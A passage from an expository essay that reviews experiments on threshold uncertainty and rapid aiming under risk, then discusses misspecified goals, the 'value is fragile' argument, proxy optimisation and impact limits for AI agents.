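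By the same calculation, a €1 chip is worthwhile for its contributor if 0.05 + 15/R is at least 1, where R is the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. So cooperation should break down when R exceeds about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
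| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

With a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With widths of 20 and 30, every group suffered the loss. The change is as abrupt as the theory predicts. However, the theory also predicts that nobody will contribute beyond the dividing line, and many students there gave their ten cheap chips. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and not a replication.

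### Later tests

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out two limits of the 2014 experiment. Participants contributed only once, so they could not react to what others did. Each group also faced the same uncertainty throughout, whereas a real warning would arrive after a period of greater uncertainty, by which time cooperation might already have collapsed.

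Their own experiment had 240 participants in groups of six. Each started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range was narrower.

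| Information about the threshold | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the last five rounds. Contributions in the first five rounds did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so it is still unknown whether a warning can restore cooperation that has already collapsed. Only 20 percent of the groups that received the narrower warning gave the $132 needed to be certain of avoiding the loss, although that came to just $22 per person. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 percent is too small to be statistically significant.

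Hurlstone and colleagues treat their results as consistent with those of 2014, but the ranges in the two experiments are not directly comparable. The successful warning in their experiment placed the threshold within 10 percent of its average value. The 2014 range of 135 to 165 chips was also within 10 percent of its average, yet every group given it failed. Cooperation probably doesn't begin at any general level of precision, since the dividing line depends on what contributions cost and how much the group stands to lose.

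Uncertainty also seems to have harmed cooperation less in their experiment. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, a perfectly cooperative group should contribute only about $107, because the last dollars would reduce the risk too little to be worth contributing. The uncertain groups averaged $101. Most of the shortfall from $120 could therefore be a sensible response to the odds rather than free-riding. In the 2012 and 2014 experiments, by contrast, a cooperative group would have contributed more under uncertainty, so the drop in contributions there was a failure to cooperate.

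Groups may also be able to buy better information. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which participants could pay to learn an uncertain threshold privately. Groups reached the threshold more often when members had this option, and more often still when they could see who had paid.

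Fernández Domingos and colleagues model the same choice in a simulated population whose members tend to copy successful strategies. Information makes groups more successful when it is cheap and less successful when it is expensive. For someone who keeps the information private, it is never worth more than a contribution costs, because they could always contribute without knowing the threshold, and knowing it can save them at most a wasted contribution. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation can take hold at lower levels of risk.

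## How well people choose where to aim

When a person aims alone, the best aim depends only on the payoffs and on how widely that person's own attempts scatter, so there is no need to guess what other people will contribute. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have tested whether people can find the best aim, mostly with movements that take about a second or less.

### Touching a target beside a penalty

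The best-known task comes from Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy. A target circle appears on a touch screen, partly overlapped by a penalty circle, and the subject must touch the screen before time runs out. In their 2006 paper, *Sensori-motor choices based on a rapid judgment of expected gain*, the six subjects had 700 milliseconds after a beep. A hit on the target earned 100 points. A hit on the penalty circle lost the subject 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the part of the experiment, and a touch in the overlap counted as both. A thousand points were worth 10 cents.

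The experimenters measure how widely a subject's touches scatter, then use this to calculate the subject's average score for each possible aim point in the layout. The ideal aim is the point with the highest average. This is the same calculation as in the standard example, but with circles instead of a line.

One of the six subjects had a σ of 3.81 mm. Suppose both circles have a radius of 9 mm and their centres are 9 mm apart. For this subject, moving the aim directly away from the penalty circle has the following effect.

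| Distance of aim from target centre | Chance of hitting target | Chance of hitting penalty | Average score, penalty 100 | Average score, penalty 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mm | 94% | 41% | 52 | −113 |
| 2 mm | 91% | 24% | 68 | −26 |
| 4 mm | 84% | 11% | 73 | 29 |
| 6.5 mm | 65% | 3% | 62 | 50 |
| 9 mm | 41% | 1% | 41 | 38 |

The best shift is about 3.7 mm for the smaller penalty and 6.5 mm for the larger one. With the larger penalty, the subject should accept missing the target a third of the time.

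Subjects shifted their aim as the calculation predicts. Trommershäuser and colleagues found that the average touch moved away from the penalty circle, and moved further when the penalty was larger or the circle was closer. In a later replication, *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults' aims moved 0.97 mm on average for every millimetre the ideal aim moved. However, the ideal aims explained only about half of the variation in the actual ones, so the match is much closer for the group than for individuals.

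The result extends to throwing. In *Risk Optimisation During Ongoing Movements*, Zahno, Beck and colleagues had 20 people throw virtual balls at a target circle worth 100 points, partly covered by a penalty circle worth −500. The last point people looked at before throwing and the point where the ball landed both shifted away from the penalty circle. The landing point shifted further and was closer to the ideal aim. The researchers take this to mean that people keep adjusting for risk during the throw. It could also mean that people don't look exactly where they intend to throw.

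Experimenters often report *efficiency*, a subject's earnings as a percentage of what the ideal aim would earn on average with the same scatter. In *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes with Multiple Regions*, Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues (2004) tested six people on a harder layout with two unequal penalty regions, where the best aim is not on an obvious line of symmetry. The subjects' aims were slightly off, but five of the six earned amounts statistically indistinguishable from the best possible.

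Near-optimal earnings are weaker evidence of ideal aim than they seem. Efficiency ranged from 72 to 121 percent across subjects and sessions. Only luck can push it above 100 percent, so luck evidently still matters a lot in a session of about 300 touches, and it could easily hide a real shortfall of 10 percent. Small errors of aim also have little effect on earnings. In the example above, with the larger penalty, aiming a millimetre off lowers earnings by only 2 or 3 points out of 50. Near-optimal earnings do show that people shift their aim by roughly the right amount, which is still a considerable achievement when aiming at the centre would lose 113 points a touch.

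### Knowledge of one's own error

Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues tested whether people make the right shift by habit or by taking account of their own scatter. They made people's errors larger by moving the displayed position of the fingertip by a random amount and basing the score on the displaced position. Nobody can cancel a random displacement, so the best response was to aim further from the penalty. Subjects did so within about 120 trials.

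Määttänen, Palomäki and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game*, found the same ability with a computer game that almost reproduces the standard example. The player picks a point on a board and the computer adds a bell-curve error. The score rises from 1 at the left to 10 at a line on the right, and a shot beyond the line loses 0, 50 or 100 points. In their first study, 51 people, nearly all students, fired at 90 boards each. Halfway through, without telling the players, the computer reduced the error's σ from 1.8 to 1.5 for about half of them and raised it to 2.1 for the others. Players aimed closer to the line when their error shrank and farther from it when their error grew.

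In the standard example with a penalty of 100, the best aim would be about 5.4 before the change, and 6.1 and 4.8 after it. Before the change, the players' average aim was within 0.1 units of the game's best aim. Thirty players aimed too close to the line and 21 aimed too far from it, so here too some of the accuracy comes from averaging errors in opposite directions.

An experiment with eye movements is less encouraging. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) asked 120 people to look quickly at a horizontal bar. One half of the bar earned points and the other half lost twice as many, and both amounts grew towards the middle. After 300 trials, the experimenters added random noise to the feedback. People should have responded by moving their aim back by about 0.24 to 0.28 degrees of visual angle, but they moved it by only 0.09.

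People had some reason to discount the noise. The instructions said the computer would now use a different method to work out where they had looked, so they may have blamed the computer for the larger errors. For these trials the experimenters also paid each person based on the higher of their true and noisy scores, so people lost less money by ignoring the noise. Even so, the result suggests that people adapt more readily to some kinds of added error than to others.

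Trommershäuser and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which of two attempts suits them better. They showed their six subjects two layouts at once and let them choose by touching one. For the subject with a σ of 3.81 mm, the best aims in one pair of layouts had expected scores of 69 and 77 points. Subjects tended to prefer the layout with the higher expected score. According to the published paper, *Humans Rapidly Estimate Expected Gain in Movement Planning*, this was true whether they chose by pointing or by pressing a key, and they pointed as efficiently as with a single layout.

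Subjects did not reliably choose the layout with the higher expected score. The researchers modelled each choice as a comparison of the two expected scores plus a random error, whose standard deviation was 13 to 28 points depending on the subject. With errors of that size, a person would choose the 77-point layout over the 69-point one only 61 to 73 percent of the time. An agent deciding whether to make an attempt or call it off has to make this kind of comparison. When the two options are close in value, it would often choose wrongly but lose little by doing so.

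People also seem to misjudge the shape of their own scatter. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the penalty circle could appear above, below, left or right of the target, and subjects moved their aim away from it by similar distances in each case. Equal distances are right only if errors are equally wide in every direction, which they often aren't. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015) report in *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* that Zhang and colleagues found that people judge their scatter to be circular when it is elongated, even after long practice. This mistake could lead a darts player whose throws scatter mainly up and down to switch away from the treble 20 too early.

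### Rewards that grow towards the edge

In the touching task, every point on the target is worth the same, so a subject can aim farther from the penalty without losing points until the far side of the target gets close. In the standard example, the agent gives something up with every step away from the penalty. Ota and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. Their 37 participants pressed a button after a visual signal and were scored on their timing, with the best moment 2,300 milliseconds after the signal. The experimenters explained the scoring with a diagram beforehand.

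| Scoring rule | Best average time | Actual average time | Points earned, as share of best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises until 2,300 ms, then falls gradually | 2,300 ms | 2,301 ms | 99.6% |
| 100 points within 400 ms either side, otherwise 0 | 2,300 ms | 2,285 ms | 100.2% |
| Rises until 2,300 ms, then 0 | 2,030 ms | 2,146 ms | 92% |
| 0 until 2,300 ms, then falls gradually from 100 | 2,612 ms | 2,495 ms | 96% |

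The first two rules are symmetric, so the best aim is the middle whatever a person's scatter (σ), and people could succeed without knowing it. The last two rules have a sudden drop on one side, and under these people left little more than half the margin they needed. Fifteen of the 16 people under the third rule pressed too late, and all 12 under the fourth pressed too early.

A player whose best margin under the third rule is 270 ms has a σ of about 137 ms. If this player left a margin of only 154 ms, they would miss the deadline on about 13 percent of attempts instead of 2.5 percent. Their score would fall by less than a tenth, because a late press loses only the points for that attempt. The same error of aim would be ruinous if a late press were penalized as heavily as disaster is in the standard example.

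People can aim well even when missing on one side carries a penalty. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* reports that people adjusted their timing optimally when being early and being late carried different penalties. But in that task they had to touch a screen within a time window, and the reward didn't rise as they got closer to a sudden drop. The rising reward probably leads people to aim too close to the drop, because they see the reward rise on every attempt but go past the drop only occasionally.

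That cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward also rises towards the line in Määttänen and colleagues' game, and players there aimed about right on average. However, the game deducts points for crossing the line, while the timing task only withholds them and sounds an alarm. The game's players also had more time to learn, since their average covers 45 boards of 20 shots each, compared with 100 attempts under each rule in the timing task. And because the computer generates the error in the game, players could not overestimate their own skill.

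People also fail to choose the best aim point when it looks wrong. Ota and colleagues describe a later experiment by Wu's group in which the best aim point, given the payoffs, was inside a penalty circle and outside the target. People who had aimed well with other layouts did not aim there.

### Practice and feedback

In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016) tested whether practice helps people choose where to aim by giving them more chances to see their own errors. They had 15 people play the third version of the timing task for nine days. The players' scatter shrank until the fourth day, but their aims improved only until the second. After 2,250 attempts, ten of the 15 were still aiming in the wrong place.

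By then, not all of them were too bold. The researchers assumed that a score of x feels worth x raised to some power, and worked out which power would make each person's aim the best one. A power above 1 means that high scores count for more than their points. Eleven people had a power above 1 on the first day, but only seven did on the last. People mostly kept their tendencies, and the boldest at the start were usually still among the boldest at the end. One participant pressed at about the same moment whether their scatter was wide or narrow. Another correctly pressed closer to the deadline as their scatter shrank, but always left too much room.

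Much of these people's early boldness was probably misjudgement rather than a liking for high scores, because tastes don't usually change as much overnight as their choices did. The average power was 2.62 on the first day, which would make a score of 100 worth about six times as much as a score of 50, and 1.95 on the second, which would make it worth about four times as much. It is harder to rule out taste as the explanation for the small, stable differences that remained after a week.

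Beginners at the touching task also take too much risk. *Mo' money mo' problems* tracked people over their first 300 movements towards a target worth 100 points, which overlapped a region with a 500-point penalty. Their scatter was widest at the start, so they should have aimed furthest from the penalty region then and moved closer as they became more accurate. Instead, they started too close and moved away. The study suggests that people may need to experience the penalty before they give it enough weight.

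The experienced subjects of Wu and colleagues had practised 300 times without any penalty, and their aims showed no such drift once penalties appeared. This is the best evidence that people can plan a margin from what they know about their scatter, and do not merely back off after each penalty. They seem to need a few hundred attempts to learn their scatter, and that much practice is easy to get when the task is touching a screen.

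*Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* reports that showing people where their last 50 movements had ended did not improve their choice of aim. Wolf and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback and found that people did best when they saw their score after every movement. Those who saw where their gaze had landed and those who saw a running summary of their last 30 scores did worse, although a summary gives more information about scatter than any single result. Even the best group tended to take too much risk, with 47 percent of its movements ending too close to the penalty and 23 percent too far away.

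Competition may help too. According to *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, people who usually aimed too boldly came closer to the best aim when they played against a simulated opponent, but not when they watched one or worked with one. The effect presumably depends on how the opponent plays, so a reckless opponent could lead people to aim further from the best aim.

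### The same gamble on paper

An aim is effectively a lottery, because it gives each possible payoff some probability. Wu, Delgado and Maloney asked the same people to choose between pairs of written lotteries and between pairs of target bars that offered the same prizes. A bar's width determined how likely the person was to hit it, so each pair of bars matched a pair of written lotteries.

People took more risks in the pointing task than in the written choices. They tended to give small probabilities too much weight in the written choices, as earlier research had found, but gave small probabilities too little weight and large ones too much when pointing. They valued the prizes in much the same way in both tasks.

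For an agent near an edge, the small probability that matters is the chance of disaster. With σ = 1 in the standard example, the best aim is 7.25. An agent that gave disaster a third of its proper weight would aim at about 7.6, nearly tripling its chance of disaster from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. An agent that gave disaster three times its proper weight would aim at about 6.9. The same person might approve a cautious plan in a meeting and then steer too close to the edge when carrying it out. Someone's answers to written questions about risk may therefore poorly predict how close to an edge they will go.

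The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, one of the most widely used tests of risk-taking, gives some idea of what people do when they cannot see the edge. Each pump of a virtual balloon earns money, but the player loses everything earned on that balloon if it bursts. Players don't know when it will burst, and Määttänen and colleagues note that they typically stop too early. Part of this apparent caution comes from the scoring, which counts only the balloons that survived because researchers don't know how far the player meant to pump the others. Among 50 people who played both games, those who aimed closer to the line also tended to pump more, but the correlation was only 0.37.

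### Rare disasters and high stakes

The conditions in these experiments were unusually favourable to the people aiming. The edge was usually visible or explained in advance, feedback came within seconds, and people had hundreds of attempts. The stakes were also small. In the touching task, the largest penalty was 5 cents. Ota and colleagues paid nothing for points in their 2015 experiment, and the median bonus in the eye-movement study was €1.90. It is reasonable to maximise the average score when the stakes are this small, so the results provide little evidence about how people would aim if a single mistake could ruin them.

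Frequent penalties also make learning possible. In the example with the two circles, a subject who chose the best aim would still hit the penalty about nine times in 300 touches. In the standard example with σ = 1, the best aim leads to disaster about once in 330 attempts. A bolder agent that accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster on each attempt has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 attempts without one. If it does, it scores higher on average over those attempts than the agent with the best aim, and it has no experience that would lead it to aim more cautiously.

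Experience may even push players' aim closer to the line. In the game with the board and the line, Määttänen and colleagues found that players nearly always moved back after a penalty and typically edged forward very slightly after a success. When penalties are rare, a long run of successes could therefore move a player far forward. Players who described themselves as risk-takers reacted more strongly to both penalties and successes, and they earned fewer points.

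Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied the same problem in decisions about space missions. In their experiments, people judged the manager of a mission that had avoided failure by luck almost as favourably as the manager of a plain success. People who knew of such near-misses took more risk than people who didn't. They treated the near-miss as a success, although they could as easily have taken it as a warning.

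Whether this is a mistake depends on what the agent already knows. An agent that is unsure where the edge is may be right to go a little further after a lucky overshoot. But if it knows where the edge is, landing just short of it reveals nothing new about the danger zone. At most, the landing suggests that the agent's errors are larger than it thought, which is a reason to aim further back. A launch team that knows which fault nearly destroyed its rocket is closer to the second case. It has learned how easily that fault occurs, and the rocket's survival does not make the fault any less likely next time.

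For decisions with very high stakes, the evidence comes mostly from outside the laboratory. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues reviewed research on choices that involve a small chance of a very large loss, such as whether to insure a house against a natural disaster. They found that people often don't recognise that they face such a choice. When they do, they often ignore the available information about probabilities or keep doing what they did before. Formal decision analysis is of limited help because reliable probabilities are seldom available for rare events.

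These failures occur earlier in the process than those in the aiming experiments. A subject who presses a button 100 milliseconds too late knows there is a deadline and is trying to leave some margin, so better knowledge of their own scatter would help. It would not help a homeowner who has never thought about floods and so has chosen no margin.

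## When the goal itself is slightly wrong

In the aiming experiments, the experimenters told people which outcomes were good, but an agent can be wrong about this. Suppose that in the standard example its utility function puts the edge at 11, although the real edge is at 10. The agent then counts an outcome of 10.5 as excellent when it is actually a disaster. An agent that was uncertain about the edge would keep a wider margin, but this one has no doubts, so it keeps the usual margin from the wrong edge.

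| σ | Aim | Expected utility by its own reckoning | Real chance of disaster | Real expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.02 | 5.3 | 2.3% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 8.25 | 7.9 | 4.0% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.50 | 9.4 | 16% | −8.1 |
| 0.25 | 10.20 | 10.1 | 78% | −76 |
| 0.1 | 10.65 | 10.6 | almost 100% | −100 |

An agent with the right goal improves from 4.31 to 9.62 as σ falls from 2 to 0.1. The agent with the wrong goal does best at a σ of about 1.3, where the margin it leaves for its own imprecision also covers most of the error in its goal. Once σ falls below about 0.85, the attempt is actually worth less than 3, the value of calling it off, but the agent estimates that the attempt is worth more than at any larger σ.

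The direction of the mistake matters a lot. If the agent puts the edge at 9 instead and has σ = 0.1, it aims at about 8.65 and loses only about one unit.

### Small in wording or small in utility

Some mistakes about the goal do little harm. When σ = 1, an agent that rates disaster at −90 instead of −100 shifts its aim by 0.03 and loses less than 0.002 units.

If the agent's utility function never differs from the right one by more than ε for any outcome, the plan it chooses falls short of the best plan by at most 2ε, because the agent can overrate its own plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Moving the edge slightly, from 10 to 11, makes the two utility functions differ by up to 111 for outcomes between those values, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

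The forum post *On the fragility of values* draws much the same distinction. It argues that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out as a utility function, and that the danger is in defining them. For example, maximizing the right utility function plus an irrelevant term that ranges from 0 to 1 can lose at most one unit of utility, while leaving out a term may lose everything.

### The argument that value is fragile

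In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

Yudkowsky argues that omitting a single component of human values can ruin the result. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. One that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, might settle for the feeling alone. Another might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

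In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's reply that the three examples are rather special ways of being slightly different. Each removes a whole component instead of changing it slightly. The examples therefore do not establish the broader claim Yudkowsky has made elsewhere, that the value of a future falls off rapidly as an exact definition of happiness changes.

Yudkowsky's next premise is that nothing will restore the missing component. An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, so intelligence alone gives it no reason to add boredom. It would explore as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing it had found. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* objects that things nobody is trying to maximise can still appear in large quantities, as carbon dioxide does in the modern economy. That is true of things that are useful or are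 by-products, but it is no reason to expect novelty once exploring stops being useful.

The remaining premise, which Carlsmith makes explicit, is that something will optimise the future extremely hard. A slightly wrong utility function may closely match the right one within a familiar range of options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where the two may no longer match. The option that scores highest on the wrong function might then score no higher on the right one than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

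Carlsmith doesn't regard this as an airtight argument, since someone still has to say when and why the agreement breaks down. It also seems to prove too much, because if any difference in values is fatal, nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self. Some of Carlsmith's own friends would accept endless repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. At the extreme, though, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the future than the argument implies.

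People with different values mostly live together without disaster because none of them has unlimited power. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power. But dividing power among several agents isn't enough if none of them cares about anything worthwhile.

### Why neglected values collapse

A model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), which Neth examines in detail in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives part of the missing explanation. In the model, the world has several valuable features that all use up limited resources, and the agent maximises a *proxy*, a simplified utility function that leaves some of those features out. If the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature has fallen to its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted feature to one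 the proxy includes.

In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can fall below zero. Limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that counts only happiness chooses x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

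So maximising a proxy doesn't always leave the world worse off. Neth shows that it eventually does if the proxy omits a feature so important that the world would be worse than it is now whenever that feature was at its minimum. That condition seems plausible for consciousness and much less so for, say, variety in architecture. The result also doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, and it applies to goals that omit a feature, not to goals that draw a boundary in the wrong place.

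One modest remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising as soon as things get worse. This requires a way to tell whether true utility is falling, but not an exact measure of it. The remedy suits the example of happiness and beauty, where the decline is gradual. It would fail in the standard example, where things keep improving until the disaster, so there is no earlier decline to detect.

### How narrow the target is

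In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask what share of humanity's possible futures would be very good. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of roughly the best achievable future at 1, and call a future *mostly great* if it is worth more than 0.5. A future is worth less than 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than an even chance of the best future or extinction.

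They argue that the target is narrow even if everyone is free, rich and happy. A society might mistreat conscious machines, misunderstand wellbeing, or settle only one planet when it could have filled a galaxy with good lives. On some moral views, any one of these failures would lose most of the possible value.

The toy model calculates a future's value by multiplying several independent scores between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. With five scores drawn at random, only about one future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and fewer than 2 percent reach half of that. High-value futures are this rare mostly because the scores are multiplied. If value were the average of the five scores, roughly 70 percent of futures would reach half the value that one in a thousand reaches.

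Forethought also makes a more systematic argument without the toy model. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible. An upper limit on value makes scale matter less, but can make small evils matter much more. Suppose a perfect society around one star is halfway to the upper limit, and that bad things count separately and just as heavily. In a civilisation spanning 10²² stars, a single star's worth of misery would then cancel half of all achievable value. Adding good and bad together before applying the limit avoids this, but then a tiny change in the balance can move a future from worthless to nearly ideal.

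Someone could accept all this and still be content with much less than the best. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the best one's value as barren, since it might still be wonderful in absolute terms. Its inhabitants would have missed the best outcome without suffering a catastrophe. The narrowness of the target also doesn't show that humanity will miss it, because people may deliberately steer towards it.

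### When almost right is worse than unrelated

Brian Tomasik has argued that some slightly wrong goals would lead to much worse outcomes than completely wrong ones. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have little reason to create beings that can suffer. One with almost the right values would aim for a future full of conscious minds, and a mistake in the remaining details could make their lives terrible. Moving an AI system's goals closer to human values might therefore increase the risk of the worst outcomes.

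The same thing happens in the standard example. With σ = 0.1, an agent that puts the edge at 11 almost always causes a disaster worth −100. An agent with no interest in y leaves it at 0, which is worth 0. Suppose work on the agent's goal produces either the right goal, worth 9.62, or the goal with the edge at 11. The work is worthwhile only if the right goal is more than about ten times as likely as the wrong one.

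One reply is that most near misses would not lead to widespread suffering. Yudkowsky's imagined futures are dull or empty, and hardly any are full of suffering. Only a particular kind of mistake would preserve minds but ruin their lives. A second reply is that an agent with unrelated goals might also cause suffering, for instance by creating minds because they were useful to it. Neither reply rules out the danger or establishes how likely the bad kind of near miss is.

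Much also depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative moral views, the best future has a value of 1 and the worst has a value of −10,000. A near miss that led to the worst future would then outweigh the chance of success even if it were only a thousandth as likely. If the worst future had a value of −1 instead, a near miss that unlikely would hardly matter.

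### Limiting the agent's impact

If nobody can specify the goal exactly, designers could limit how much the agent changes. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, considers an AI agent that chooses the plan with the highest value of

u(plan) − I(plan)/R

where u is the agent's possibly mistaken utility function, I measures the plan's impact and R sets how much impact the designers tolerate. When R is very small, the agent does almost nothing. When R is very large, it maximises u as if there were no limit. The designers start with a tiny R and raise it slowly until the agent does something useful.

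This is safe only if acceptable plans become attractive well before catastrophic ones. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, acceptable plans have an impact of at most 1, and their utilities span at least 0.3. An acceptable plan must then appear by R = 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10, none can appear before R = 10, so the designers can overshoot by a factor of three. But if catastrophic plans have only twice the impact of acceptable ones, one might appear at R = 2, before an acceptable plan is guaranteed to appear.

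This remedy works poorly in the standard example. Suppose the agent never misses, puts the edge at 11, and has an impact equal to y. It then maximises y − y/R, so it does nothing if R is below 1 and goes to 11 if R is above 1. A strict cap on impact works better, because an agent with a cap of 6 stops at 6. But the cap that allows a perfect result is almost the same as the cap that allows a disaster. A measure that assigned far more impact to a botched launch than to a successful one would solve this, but designing it would require knowing what makes the launch a disaster.

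TurnTrout also points out that the buffer is only relative. Starting at R = 1 may already be too high if the units are wrong, so the designers might start with the impact of making one paperclip and go up in steps of that size.

### Giving weight to being wrong

An agent can also allow for mistakes in its own goal. Suppose it has σ = 0.1 and is 99 percent confident that the edge belongs at 11, but gives 1 percent probability to 10. It averages the two utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. Aiming at 10.65 then has an expected utility of about 9.5, and aiming at 9.83 about 9.8, so the agent aims at 9.83, short of both edges. When the probability of 10 is about 0.75 percent, aiming between the edges and aiming short of both are equally good, and above that the best aim jumps back by about 0.8 units.

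The same 1 percent doubt moves a less accurate agent's aim only slightly, from 8.25 to about 8.22 when σ = 1. Doubt helps the accurate agent most because that agent can avoid the nearer edge while giving up very little.

This calculation is easy because both utility functions use the same scale. Rival moral views often have no common scale, and Forethought shows how much that matters. Suppose three views are equally probable. The first two are those already mentioned, which rate the worst future at −10,000 and −1. Both rate a pleasant future confined to our solar system at 0.8. The third view also rates the worst future at −1 but gives the pleasant future almost no value. A cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of the pleasant future, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. A bold plan has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction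 and a 10 percent chance of the worst future.

If the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, the cautious plan is worth about 0.53 and the bold one about −333. But far more may be at stake on the view that the pleasant future has little value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a way of comparing the views that has this result, and the bold plan is then worth far more than the cautious one. An agent that doubts its goal therefore has to decide how much a loss on one view counts against a gain on another, as well as how probable each view is, and it can be wrong about both.
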